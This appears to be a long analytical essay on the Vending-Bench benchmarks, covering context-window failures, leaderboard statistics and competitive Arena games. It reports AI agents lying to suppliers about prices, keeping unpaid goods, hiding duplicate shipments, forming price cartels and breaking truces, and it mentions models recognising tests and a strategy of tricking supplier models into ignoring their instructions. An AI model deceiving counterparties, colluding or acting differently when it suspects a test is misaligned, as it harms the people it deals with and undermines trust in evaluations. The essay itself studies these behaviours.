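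A high correlation wouldn't show that a full window causes breakdowns either, because both columns depend on how many tokens an agent goes through each day. Suppose every agent breaks down after producing and reading 20,000 tokens, well before its 30,000-token memory is full. An agent that goes through 1,000 tokens a day would break down on day 20 and would have filled its memory on day 30, while one that goes through 500 a day would break down on day 40 and would have filled its memory on day 60. Across many such agents the correlation would be perfect, even though a full memory caused none of the breakdowns.

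A breakdown can also delay when the memory fills, because an agent that only skips from day to day adds little text to its history. This may be why Gemini 2.0 Pro's memory didn't fill until day 111, even though it stopped selling on day 25. Counting tokens or messages instead of days would have avoided much of this problem.

Averaging across runs is also a problem. If the four Gemini 1.5 Flash runs without a sale count as stopping on day zero, the model's average of 15 days comes entirely from one run in which sales continued until about day 75. The +6 days in the table then matches none of the model's runs. A proper test would compare the two dates within each run.

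### Harm from long input and harm from lost information

A full context window could harm a run in two ways. The model may use its input less well because there is so much of it, or it may need something the harness has already dropped to make room, such as a supplier's address or the fact that an order is on its way. A smaller memory should help if the problem is long input, but make things worse if the problem is lost information.

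In the experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than those with less, which suggests that the harm came from long input rather than lost information. The agents with less memory didn't compensate by taking more notes, since the use of memory tools barely differed between the three memory sizes. But the experiment tested only one weak model, with five runs per setting. Only two of the five runs at 30,000 tokens ended with a higher net worth than they started with, so one more success or failure could have changed the order of the averages.

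The transcripts are also evidence that lost information didn't cause the first mistake. The agent went wrong on the morning of the date given in its confirmation email, when the order was still recent. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full, so in a typical run it had not yet lost any information. Lost information could still have made recovery harder, because after an agent has argued with a supplier for weeks, its last 30,000 tokens may contain little else.

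An agent in Vending-Bench can still get most of what it needs after the details have left its context window, because it can look up its stock, cash and old emails at any time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day in its scratchpad but never read one back. An agent that doesn't look up this information will miss it whether or not it has left the window.

The evidence against harm from long input is weaker than it seems. Backlund and Petersson expected such harm to appear while the context window was filling. But if long input raises the risk of a breakdown, the risk stays high once the window is full. If the chance of a breakdown were 2% per day from then on, the average wait would be 50 days, almost exactly the gap between full window and breakdown for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A long gap is therefore compatible with harm from either long input or lost information.

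### Does 30,000 tokens count as long?

The 30,000-token cap was far below what the models could accept, but a model's performance can decline long before it reaches its limit. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted filler between the facts and the question. They kept the facts together at the start, where models find them most easily, and separately checked whether a model could recite them.

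Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited the facts word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems that the researchers had padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. Since the model had little trouble finding the facts in these cases, the length itself must have done some harm.

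The stronger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on school mathematics problems, 3 on programming and 1 on general knowledge. It lost nothing on a simple task of adding three numbers from a list. Losses of this size might matter over a thousand decisions, but they don't look large enough to explain why a model wrote to the FBI about a $2 fee.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested newer models at greater lengths by changing how much text an agent has to read for the same task, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of material, 84% with 32,000, 34% with 128,000 and 14.7% with 256,000. Some of this decline comes from extra work, because a larger shop catalogue also has more products to check. But the model still did well at 32,000 tokens, which is roughly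 Vending-Bench's cap.

Zeng and colleagues describe a failure similar to what happened in the vending runs. An agent had to search a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products for all those that met certain criteria. It read the first 100, found no match and stopped, as if it had seen the whole catalogue. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of error when it checked its storage once and treated the answer as final.

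### Errors that lead to more errors

The content of an agent's history may also matter, apart from its length or any information lost from it. After a breakdown, the recent history consists largely of the agent's own mistakes, which may make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separated this effect from the effect of length.

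The researchers gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any decline since turn 1 comes from the length of the history. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors are causing the additional decline.

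Longer histories and earlier errors both lowered accuracy. Length hardly affected very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added more errors to it. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

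This explanation fits o3-mini's 1,300 messages well. Every failed call added another example of announcing a tool without using it, until the window may have contained little else. But o3-mini is a reasoning model, and versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering weren't affected by their earlier mistakes in the addition task, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the explanation to hold, either some reasoning models must lack this resistance, or it must not carry over from adding numbers to running a business.

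Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. They made these judgements by hand and note that it is often debatable whether a given step was a mistake, so the percentages are only rough evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory task.

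### When a shorter memory helps

Hiding older turns should help if an agent's own mistakes lead it astray. In the adding task, accuracy did improve as Sinha and colleagues shortened the window. Mittal (2026) found the opposite in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which covered nine models and 10,664 runs on tasks such as tracking several account balances through a series of transactions. The models received the same transactions in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a trimmed history, or all at once in a single message.

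The odds of success fell as the number of steps grew in all three conditions. Each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.64 with the full history, 0.67 with a single message and 0.50 with the trimmed history. Trimming the history to keep the input short made the decline steeper, which is evidence against long input as the main cause.

The two studies can both be right because their tasks differ. A model adding numbers needs only the latest total, so it loses little when older turns are removed. If it has to track several balances, it may still need something from those turns. Vending-Bench is probably closer to the adding task, since the agent can look up its cash and stock at any time. That would explain why GPT-4o mini did better with less memory, if the difference was real.

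Mittal also found that the first error typically came about a third of the way through a run and that agents rarely recovered from it. In 21% of runs, the model at some point produced output that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this became more common in longer runs, much as in o3-mini's case. But the tasks are artificial, and many of the models are small or old. GPT-4o mini, for instance, solved a search task every time when it took four steps and 7% of the time when it took sixteen. Current models would do far better, so the results are better evidence of how runs fail than of how long today's agents last.

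*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) supports the point about recovery with a different method. Agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong choice, even in environments without randomness, while those that compared the likely consequences of several steps before acting recovered consistently. A vending agent that had considered what it would expect to see if the delivery were merely late might have recovered sooner.

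### How often is missing information the cause?

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, database, operating-system and robot tasks, and sorted the failures into seven types. Unlike Vending-Bench, the paper distinguishes "memory limitation", where a fact has dropped out of the context window, from "catastrophic forgetting", where the model ignores a fact that is still there. In one case of catastrophic forgetting, an agent told to buy only new goods later put a refurbished item in its basket while the instruction was still in the window.

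Memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of failures. The other 72.5% were planning errors, misunderstood instructions, trouble with the environment and early mistakes that later steps built on. Information that had left the context window therefore caused well under a third of the failures. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model classified the failures, and Wang and colleagues checked it against a human on only 40 runs. The types also overlap. For example, a vending agent that assumes a delivery arrived on the promised date, then ignores the arrival email, has both made a false assumption and built on an early mistake.

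Other work also suggests that agents can fail even when they have the information they need. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, cites research in which web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to under 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history. The relevant facts were still in the context window, and the agents failed mostly because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that length alone didn't explain agents' failures in long runs. Agents struggled most when they had to track facts that changed over many steps, which is much of the work of running a shop.

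The most plausible explanation for the Vending-Bench breakdowns is that the agent misread a delivery date, did not check again, and became less likely to recover as the record of its own confusion grew. Long input may have contributed, but the breakdowns did not require a full context window.

### What a time horizon would pick up

On METR's tasks, an agent fails whether it lacks the necessary knowledge or has it but gets lost after a misleading error message. Breakdowns of the second kind can therefore lower a time horizon, but the time horizon can't show that they are the reason.

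Task length also limits which problems a time horizon can detect. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, which leaves little room for a problem that develops over hundreds of steps. The longer tasks in the TH2 suite, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, leave more. But the delivery mistake often occurred with an agent's first order, so it could appear in a short task if the right response to an error was to wait. In software work, an error usually has a cause that the agent can find and fix, so persistent investigation tends to help. In the vending business, the same persistence took agents further and further from the original problem, which would have resolved itself.

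A time horizon also combines how often an agent makes mistakes with how well it recovers from them. Sinha and colleagues give a simple formula for an agent that never recovers. If it gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Now take two agents. The careful one makes a mistake once in 2,000 steps and never recovers. The resilient one makes a mistake once in 100 steps but recovers from 95% of them. Both make an unrecoverable mistake about once in 2,000 steps, so both can complete about 1,386 steps half the time, and a time horizon would rank them as equals.

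Running a vending machine could quickly show the difference between the careful agent and the resilient one. Suppose ten deliveries come later than expected, and both agents misread each delay. The careful agent fails at the first delivery, while the resilient agent gets past all ten about 60% of the time.

Repeated attempts at the same task could reveal some of these breakdowns, since an agent that breaks down only occasionally would succeed on some attempts and fail on others. But Nguyen and Fithian found that such mixed results are rare on METR's tasks, so those tasks seem to cause few occasional breakdowns.

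## Vending-Bench 2: a full simulated year scored in dollars

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025, when most leading models could already keep a simulated vending machine selling until the end of a run. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where AI agents served real customers and decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to buy from. The new simulation adds the kinds of problems those agents faced.

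### What changed

The agent does the same job as before, with the same $500 and the same $2 daily fee, and Andon Labs kept the equations that determine sales. The people the agent deals with are more difficult, though, and Andon Labs lists four changes:

- Some suppliers are dishonest. They quote unreasonable prices, or offer one deal and then switch to a worse one.
- Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can, so the agent has to bargain.
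- Deliveries can arrive late, and a supplier the agent trusts can go out of business.
- Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand costly refunds.

Vending-Bench 2 gives agents better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. An agent whose goods haven't arrived can set a reminder to check its storage the next day, which might have prevented several of the failures in the first version.

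| | First Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal end of a run | 2,000 messages | One simulated year |
| Messages per run | Up to 2,000 | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Tokens per run | About 25 million | 60 to 100 million |
| Context window | 30,000 tokens | 69,000 tokens |
| Bankrupt after | 10 days of unpaid fees | More than 10 days of unpaid fees |
| Score | Cash plus unsold stock | Money in the bank |

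*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, gives the window size. It also says that the harness trims older text automatically and that the instructions put the price of the agent's output at $100 per million tokens. Andon Labs describes the 60 to 100 million tokens as output, but that would be at least 10,000 tokens per message, so the total probably includes text that the model reads again at each step. If agents wrote that much and paid for all of it, they would owe $6,000 to $10,000, more than the first leader had in the bank at the end of its year.

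A fixed year removes the advantage that terse agents had under a message limit. The two agents in the earlier example, which each made $13 a day, would both trade for 365 days and finish with about $5,200.

The score is the cash in the agent's bank account at the end of the year. Unsold stock counts for nothing, so a good agent runs its stock down in the last weeks. In the first study, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet run reached the highest net worth of any run partly because it kept ordering goods it didn't need. Under the new scoring, those orders would count as a loss. Andon Labs also explains in the instructions exactly how it will judge the agent, so a low score is harder to blame on a misunderstanding of the goal.

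### From $5,478 to $16,484

Gemini 3 Pro led the first leaderboard with $5,478, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 came out shortly afterwards and scored $4,967. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was first with $15,515, nearly three times the earlier best. Of the three new models added in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came closest to that score. Gemini 4 Carbon had passed them all by mid-November, according to a short report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

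The table shows a selection of models. The last column is the gain over the starting $500, divided by 365 days.

| | Money balance | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $43.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41.10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $28.60 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | $25.00 |
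| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $25.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $23.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | $13.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | $13.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 | $12.20 |

Gemini 3 Pro made $13.60 a day, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 made in the first version, where suppliers were easier to deal with. Gemini 4 Carbon made about three times as much.

Newer models did not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 finished below Opus 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th when Andon Labs tested it in November. The Grok models improved more steadily, from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $3,887 for Grok 4.5, $9,047 for Grok 4.6 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

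### Which ranks are real

Each leaderboard score is an average over five runs with a plus-or-minus figure, such as $15,515 ± $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard doesn't define that figure. It could be a standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, or a standard deviation, which measures how much single runs differ. With five runs, the standard deviation is about 2.24 times the standard error.

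A standard error seems more likely, because leaderboards usually report one with an average. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* mentions a standard error in the data for that benchmark, which Andon Labs also makes. This is only a hint, so the implications of each reading are worth checking.

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap less than about twice this size could easily be due to chance, and with only five runs per model, the threshold should be somewhat higher. This table shows the calculation for the top ten models in late September, before Andon Labs added GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5. It assumes the ± figures are standard errors.

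| | ± | Lead over next model | Standard error of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,074 | $4,333 | $2,353 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2,094 | $245 | $2,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $1,181 | $1,317 | $1,785 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1,338 | $572 | $2,089 |
| Grok 4.6 | $1,604 | $733 | $1,936 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1,084 | $150 | $1,340 |
| GLM-5.3 | $787 | $146 | $1,577 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,367 | $494 | $1,918 |
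| GPT-5.5 | $1,346 | $181 | $1,397 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $373 | | |

No two adjacent models in the ranking are separated by a statistically clear margin. Even GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is only 1.8 times its standard error. Opus 5's results varied so much between runs that its lead over GPT-5.6 Terra, eight places below it, is not statistically clear either. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks one place below Opus 5, but its lead over Terra is more certain.

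If the figures are standard deviations instead, the numbers in the last column shrink by a factor of 2.24. GPT-6 Astra is then clearly first, but any two neighbours from second place to tenth are still too close to separate. The leaderboard can therefore distinguish a $15,000 model from an $8,000 one, but the order of models a few hundred dollars apart is mostly chance. The same caution applies to the $1,947 fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

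More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but they are expensive. According to Andon Labs, one simulated year costs $810 in fees for GPT-6 Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, and twenty runs of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $16,000. The September models had six runs each, too few to reduce the uncertainty much.

Runs still vary much less relative to earnings than they did in early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coefficient of variation in the first version was at least 0.71. If the ± figures for the September top ten are standard errors, the coefficients there range from 0.11 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.42 for Opus 5, with GPT-6 Astra at 0.15. If the ± figures are standard deviations, every coefficient is less than half as large.

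### Two ways to average

Visitors to the leaderboard can switch from the ordinary (arithmetic) mean to the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n runs' results. The two means can rank models differently. Suppose one model earns $4,000 in one run and $16,000 in another, while a second earns $9,000 both times. The first model has the higher arithmetic mean, $10,000 against $9,000. But its geometric mean is $8,000 (the square root of 4,000 × 16,000), which is below the second model's $9,000.

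The geometric mean lowers the rank of a model with uneven results, and a single run that ends with nothing reduces it to zero. The switch could change which model is second in the September table. Opus 5 stays ahead of Opus 4.7 if the ± figures are standard deviations, but their order would reverse if the figures are standard errors. In that case, by a standard approximation, the geometric means are roughly $10,400 for Opus 5 and $10,700 for Opus 4.7.

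The right average depends on the purpose. Someone with a hundred vending machines would care most about the arithmetic mean, since good and bad machines offset each other, while someone with a single machine has more reason to prefer the steadier model.

### Do agents still go bankrupt?

An agent that does nothing in Vending-Bench 2 goes bankrupt before the year ends. Its starting $500 covers the daily fee for 250 days, and it goes bankrupt about eleven days later. In the first version, such an agent could end its run with most of its money.

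The leading models no longer go bankrupt. The ± figures are enough to show this without the results of individual runs, because none of five runs can be more than four standard errors below their mean. The lowest possible result for any run in the September top ten is therefore about $2,100, for GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra's worst run must have ended with at least $11,200. (If the figures are standard deviations, these minimums are higher.) All fifty runs made a profit. In the first study, by contrast, Backlund and Petersson found that every model had runs that derailed.

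Weaker models still fail. Grok 4.3 ended with an average of $35, having lost nearly all its starting money. If balances can't fall below zero, no run ended with more than about $200, so every run failed. Andon Labs doesn't say whether these runs ended in bankruptcy or continued to the end of the year. Other models among the 63 on the September leaderboard probably lost money too, since Andon Labs restricts one of its charts to profitable models.

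A profitable agent could also stop trading halfway through the year and keep its money, and the final balance alone wouldn't show it. But Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. Survival no longer distinguishes these models, as was already true by the end of the first version, and they now differ in how well they trade.

### Steady work and cheap stock

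According to Andon Labs, the top earners use tools steadily and buy at low prices. Gemini 3 Pro mostly looked for suppliers whose prices were low from the start and negotiated less, while other models got good prices through persistent negotiation.

Purchase prices have a large effect on profit. In the earlier example, a can of cola cost $1.00 wholesale and sold for $2.40, a profit of $1.40. An agent that pays 40% more makes $1.00 a can, so its profit falls by 29% even if it sells as many cans. GPT-5.1, which earned little in the first months of the benchmark, once bought soda at $2.40 a can, which would have left no profit at the example's selling price. It also paid a supplier before getting the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Andon Labs thought the model trusted its surroundings too much.

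Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case of a newer model that trades badly. Andon Labs compared it with Opus 4.7 and found several differences:

- Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".
- Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.
- Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty.
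- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes.

The result surprised Andon Labs, so it repeated the test with a lower setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Opus 4.8 earned much more at "High" than at "Max", though still less than Opus 4.7. At "Max", Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens and reached its context limit more often, so the harness had to compact the history, replacing it with a shorter version, more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost useful information in these compactions.

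That would be a failure caused by lost information, and the evidence from the first version of the benchmark was mostly against that kind of failure. The explanation is plausible for Opus 4.8 but is only a hypothesis, and the next model didn't follow the pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 earned about the same amount at every effort setting, always less than Opus 4.7, so less thinking didn't improve its results.

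Opus 4.8 also makes different mistakes from the models of early 2025. A model that pays a $9,000 membership fee has made a bad deal but may still run the shop sensibly afterwards, whereas the earlier model that wrote to the FBI had lost track of its business. A Vending-Bench 2 score therefore partly measures bargaining and resistance to fraud, which METR's software tasks hardly test.

### Where the $63,000 comes from

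When Andon Labs released the benchmark, it estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, more than eleven times Gemini 3 Pro's balance. It based the calculation on three assumptions:

1. The agent sells the most profitable goods that any model had found in the first runs, which were family-size bags of Doritos.
2. It negotiates its suppliers down to half price.
3. It spends about the first 60 days collecting sales data and then works out the best mix of products and prices.

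On these assumptions, the machine makes $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or $62,212 in total. Adding the starting $500 gives roughly $63,000. Gemini 4 Carbon's $16,484 is about a quarter of this.

Andon Labs considers the first two assumptions conservative. Its real vending machines have sold tungsten cubes, which are worth far more than crisps, for $500 each, and people often talk the machines into giving things away. The half-price assumption also looks reasonable given later results, since Opus 4.7 paid about half what Opus 4.8 did.

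The other parts are harder to judge. At $1.40 profit per item, making $206 a day would take about 147 sales a day, while Gemini 4 Carbon's result would take about 33 after allowing for the daily fee. The estimate therefore depends on much higher margins and on customers who keep buying all year. None of the three assumptions allows for refunds, late deliveries or suppliers that close, although Andon Labs added these difficulties to the simulation.

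Epoch AI describes the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach, and concludes that even top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. That conclusion is too strong, because Andon Labs calculated the figure rather than observing it. A person could test it by playing the full year, which would take about 27 hours at the pace of the participant in the first study, who needed five hours for 67 simulated days. Until someone does, the $63,000 is best read as a sign that models have room to improve.

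### A score without a ceiling

Andon Labs deliberately gave the benchmark no maximum score. On a test with a fixed number of questions, the best models eventually approach 100% and the test can no longer distinguish them. A score in dollars has no such limit, so Vending-Bench 2 should remain useful as models improve.

The drawback is that the very highest scores would require exploiting the simulation, which an agent might do without being any good at running a shop. In Andon Labs' outline of a perfect strategy, the agent starts with extremely valuable goods, well beyond what vending machines usually hold. It then persuades its suppliers to hand them over for free, which is possible because the suppliers are also language models and a clever message can trick them into ignoring their instructions. Finally, it exploits the sales equations, which Backlund and Petersson published with the first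 version of the benchmark.

There is some evidence that models know enough to try. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. But this doesn't seem to have helped. 新智元 reports that it suspected supplier failures were traps and complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result, and the model also had trouble remembering things.

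Awareness of being tested could affect scores in either direction. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour. In the vending simulation, an agent might become timid because it expects a trap, or take liberties because it believes no real customer will suffer.

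Lying to suppliers is a more common way to gain an advantage. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid the lower amounts. In another, it told a new supplier that it was already getting a discount its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

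These tactics make money in a simulation where nobody sues and losing a supplier's goodwill does little harm. The agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, which encourages such tactics to some extent. Part of a high score may come from conduct that would ruin a real business. But a high score doesn't require dishonesty. Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie, and Astra earned more than all three models above.

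The objection applies more to future scores than to current ones. A well-run vending machine with cheap stock might plausibly make $40 a day without getting free goods or selling tungsten cubes. If a model suddenly earned $200,000, someone would have to read its transcripts to tell whether it had become better at running the business or had exploited a flaw in the simulation.

### A straight line through the records

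Andon Labs fits a straight line to the best score by release date. The line rises by $822 a month, with an R² of 0.95. Gemini 4 Carbon was not yet part of that fit, so its score is a rough check on the line. Carbon became generally available on 10 November 2026, almost a year after Gemini 3 Pro (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Adding twelve months at $822 a month to Gemini 3 Pro's balance gives about $15,300, and Carbon scored $16,484. The difference is about the size of GPT-6 Astra's ± figure, so the new record is compatible with the line.

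The R² makes progress look more regular than it was. The line is fitted only to models that set a record when they came out, and a series of records can't go down. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 all scored below the best result at the time, so the fit excludes them. Record scores are also somewhat inflated, because a model is more likely to set a record if its few runs happened to go well.

Andon Labs fits a separate line to Chinese models. The line rises by $1,047 a month and is about 111 days behind the Western one. Andon Labs projects that the two lines will cross in October 2027, but this depends on a difference in slope of only $225 a month. In the September table, GPT-6 Astra was $7,200 ahead of GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model, and closing that gap at $225 a month would take 32 months.

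The choice of a straight line matters even more for longer forecasts. If the best score rises by $822 a month from Gemini 4 Carbon's $16,484, it will reach $63,000 in the middle of 2031. If it instead keeps tripling every year, as it did in the benchmark's first year, it will reach $63,000 in early 2028. One year of scores, most of them uncertain by $1,000 or more, isn't enough to tell which forecast is more accurate.

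## How results change with competitors or real customers

In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that charges too much sells less, but it has no competitors to take its customers. The customers are simulated and follow fixed equations. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, which adds competitors, and Make Me a Million-Bench, which uses real customers and real money.

### Several machines at one location

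In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Andon Labs lets the agents collaborate and trade but scores each one on its own bank balance. The agents can also email and send money to each other, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, which summarises a RuntimeWire article.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells in Ukrainian a TechCrunch report on the July 2026 games. Each agent used a human name and knew that its rivals were AI models, but not which model was behind which name. The agents could report each other to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and management never stepped in.

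Small price differences matter far more in the Arena than in the single-player version, because Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option, as Andon Labs noted in May. In the single-player version, cutting the price of a $2.15 drink by one cent would raise sales by less than 1% at an elasticity of −1.5.

### A price floor of $2.15

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the July round. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted in Reece (2026).

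Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but decided not to report Sol, reasoning that undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 then matched Sol's $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

This table shows the effect of a one-cent price difference if 30 customers a day (a made-up number) buy the cheapest drink and split evenly between machines that sell it at the same price.

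| | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| All three charge $1.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Breaking the agreement nearly triples Sol's profit until the others respond. If the three then keep undercutting each other down to $1.60, each earns less than a sixth of what it earned at the start. An agent can therefore do well or badly depending on whether its rivals hold their prices, even if its skill at running a machine stays the same.

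### What the models were willing to do

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later suggested price floors and proposed that the competitors divide the products among themselves.

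Earlier Claude models had behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted an invitation to coordinate prices, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and threatened a price war against any competitor that charged less. In five games in June against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate collusion, although earlier in one of those games it had ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude.

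Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other, internal business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 wrote roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. This explains only part of the difference, because Fable 5 also wrote more than twice as many emails about coordination per email sent as Opus 4.8 did.

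The three models in the September round, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, didn't collude. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did so even without competitors, since the false price claims that Andon Labs quotes from them come from single-player runs. In one example, Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that was charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45, then told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45.

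Opus 5.5 cut its price per soda from $1.35 to $1.00 by telling a new supplier about an invented discount, which the supplier matched. For a machine that sells ten sodas a day, this would save about $1,280 a year, almost as much as Grok 4.7's single-player lead over Opus 5.5. Keeping unpaid goods or hiding duplicate shipments, as GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did, adds to profit more directly. GPT-6 Sol also sold stock that it had promised to take off sale.

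Refusing refunds seems to have made less difference. Over the six July games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total and Sol refunded $655, yet Sol finished first. Matching Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 about $108 more per game, a small amount next to balances of around $7,000.

Misconduct doesn't guarantee a high score. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five games and still finished last. In April, GPT-5.5 used clean tactics and beat Claude Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes the account of GPT-5.5's win from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He has an interest in the comparison but was citing Andon Labs' results.

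These tactics make profit a poor measure of how long an agent can keep working. A single email that lies about a competitor's price can lower an agent's costs for the rest of the year. If two models both trade to the end and only one is willing to send that email, the difference in their balances doesn't show which could work for longer. In the Arena, the balance also depends on whether the other agents believe an offer, keep a promise or start a price war.

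### Does the single-player order carry over?

In coverage of the July round, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic both reported $11,182 as Opus 5's balance against competitors, but that is its single-player score. TechFeed distinguishes the two results and reports that Opus 5 came second against competitors, with about $7,000.

| | Single-player | Arena | Change |
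|---|---|---|---|
| **July** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
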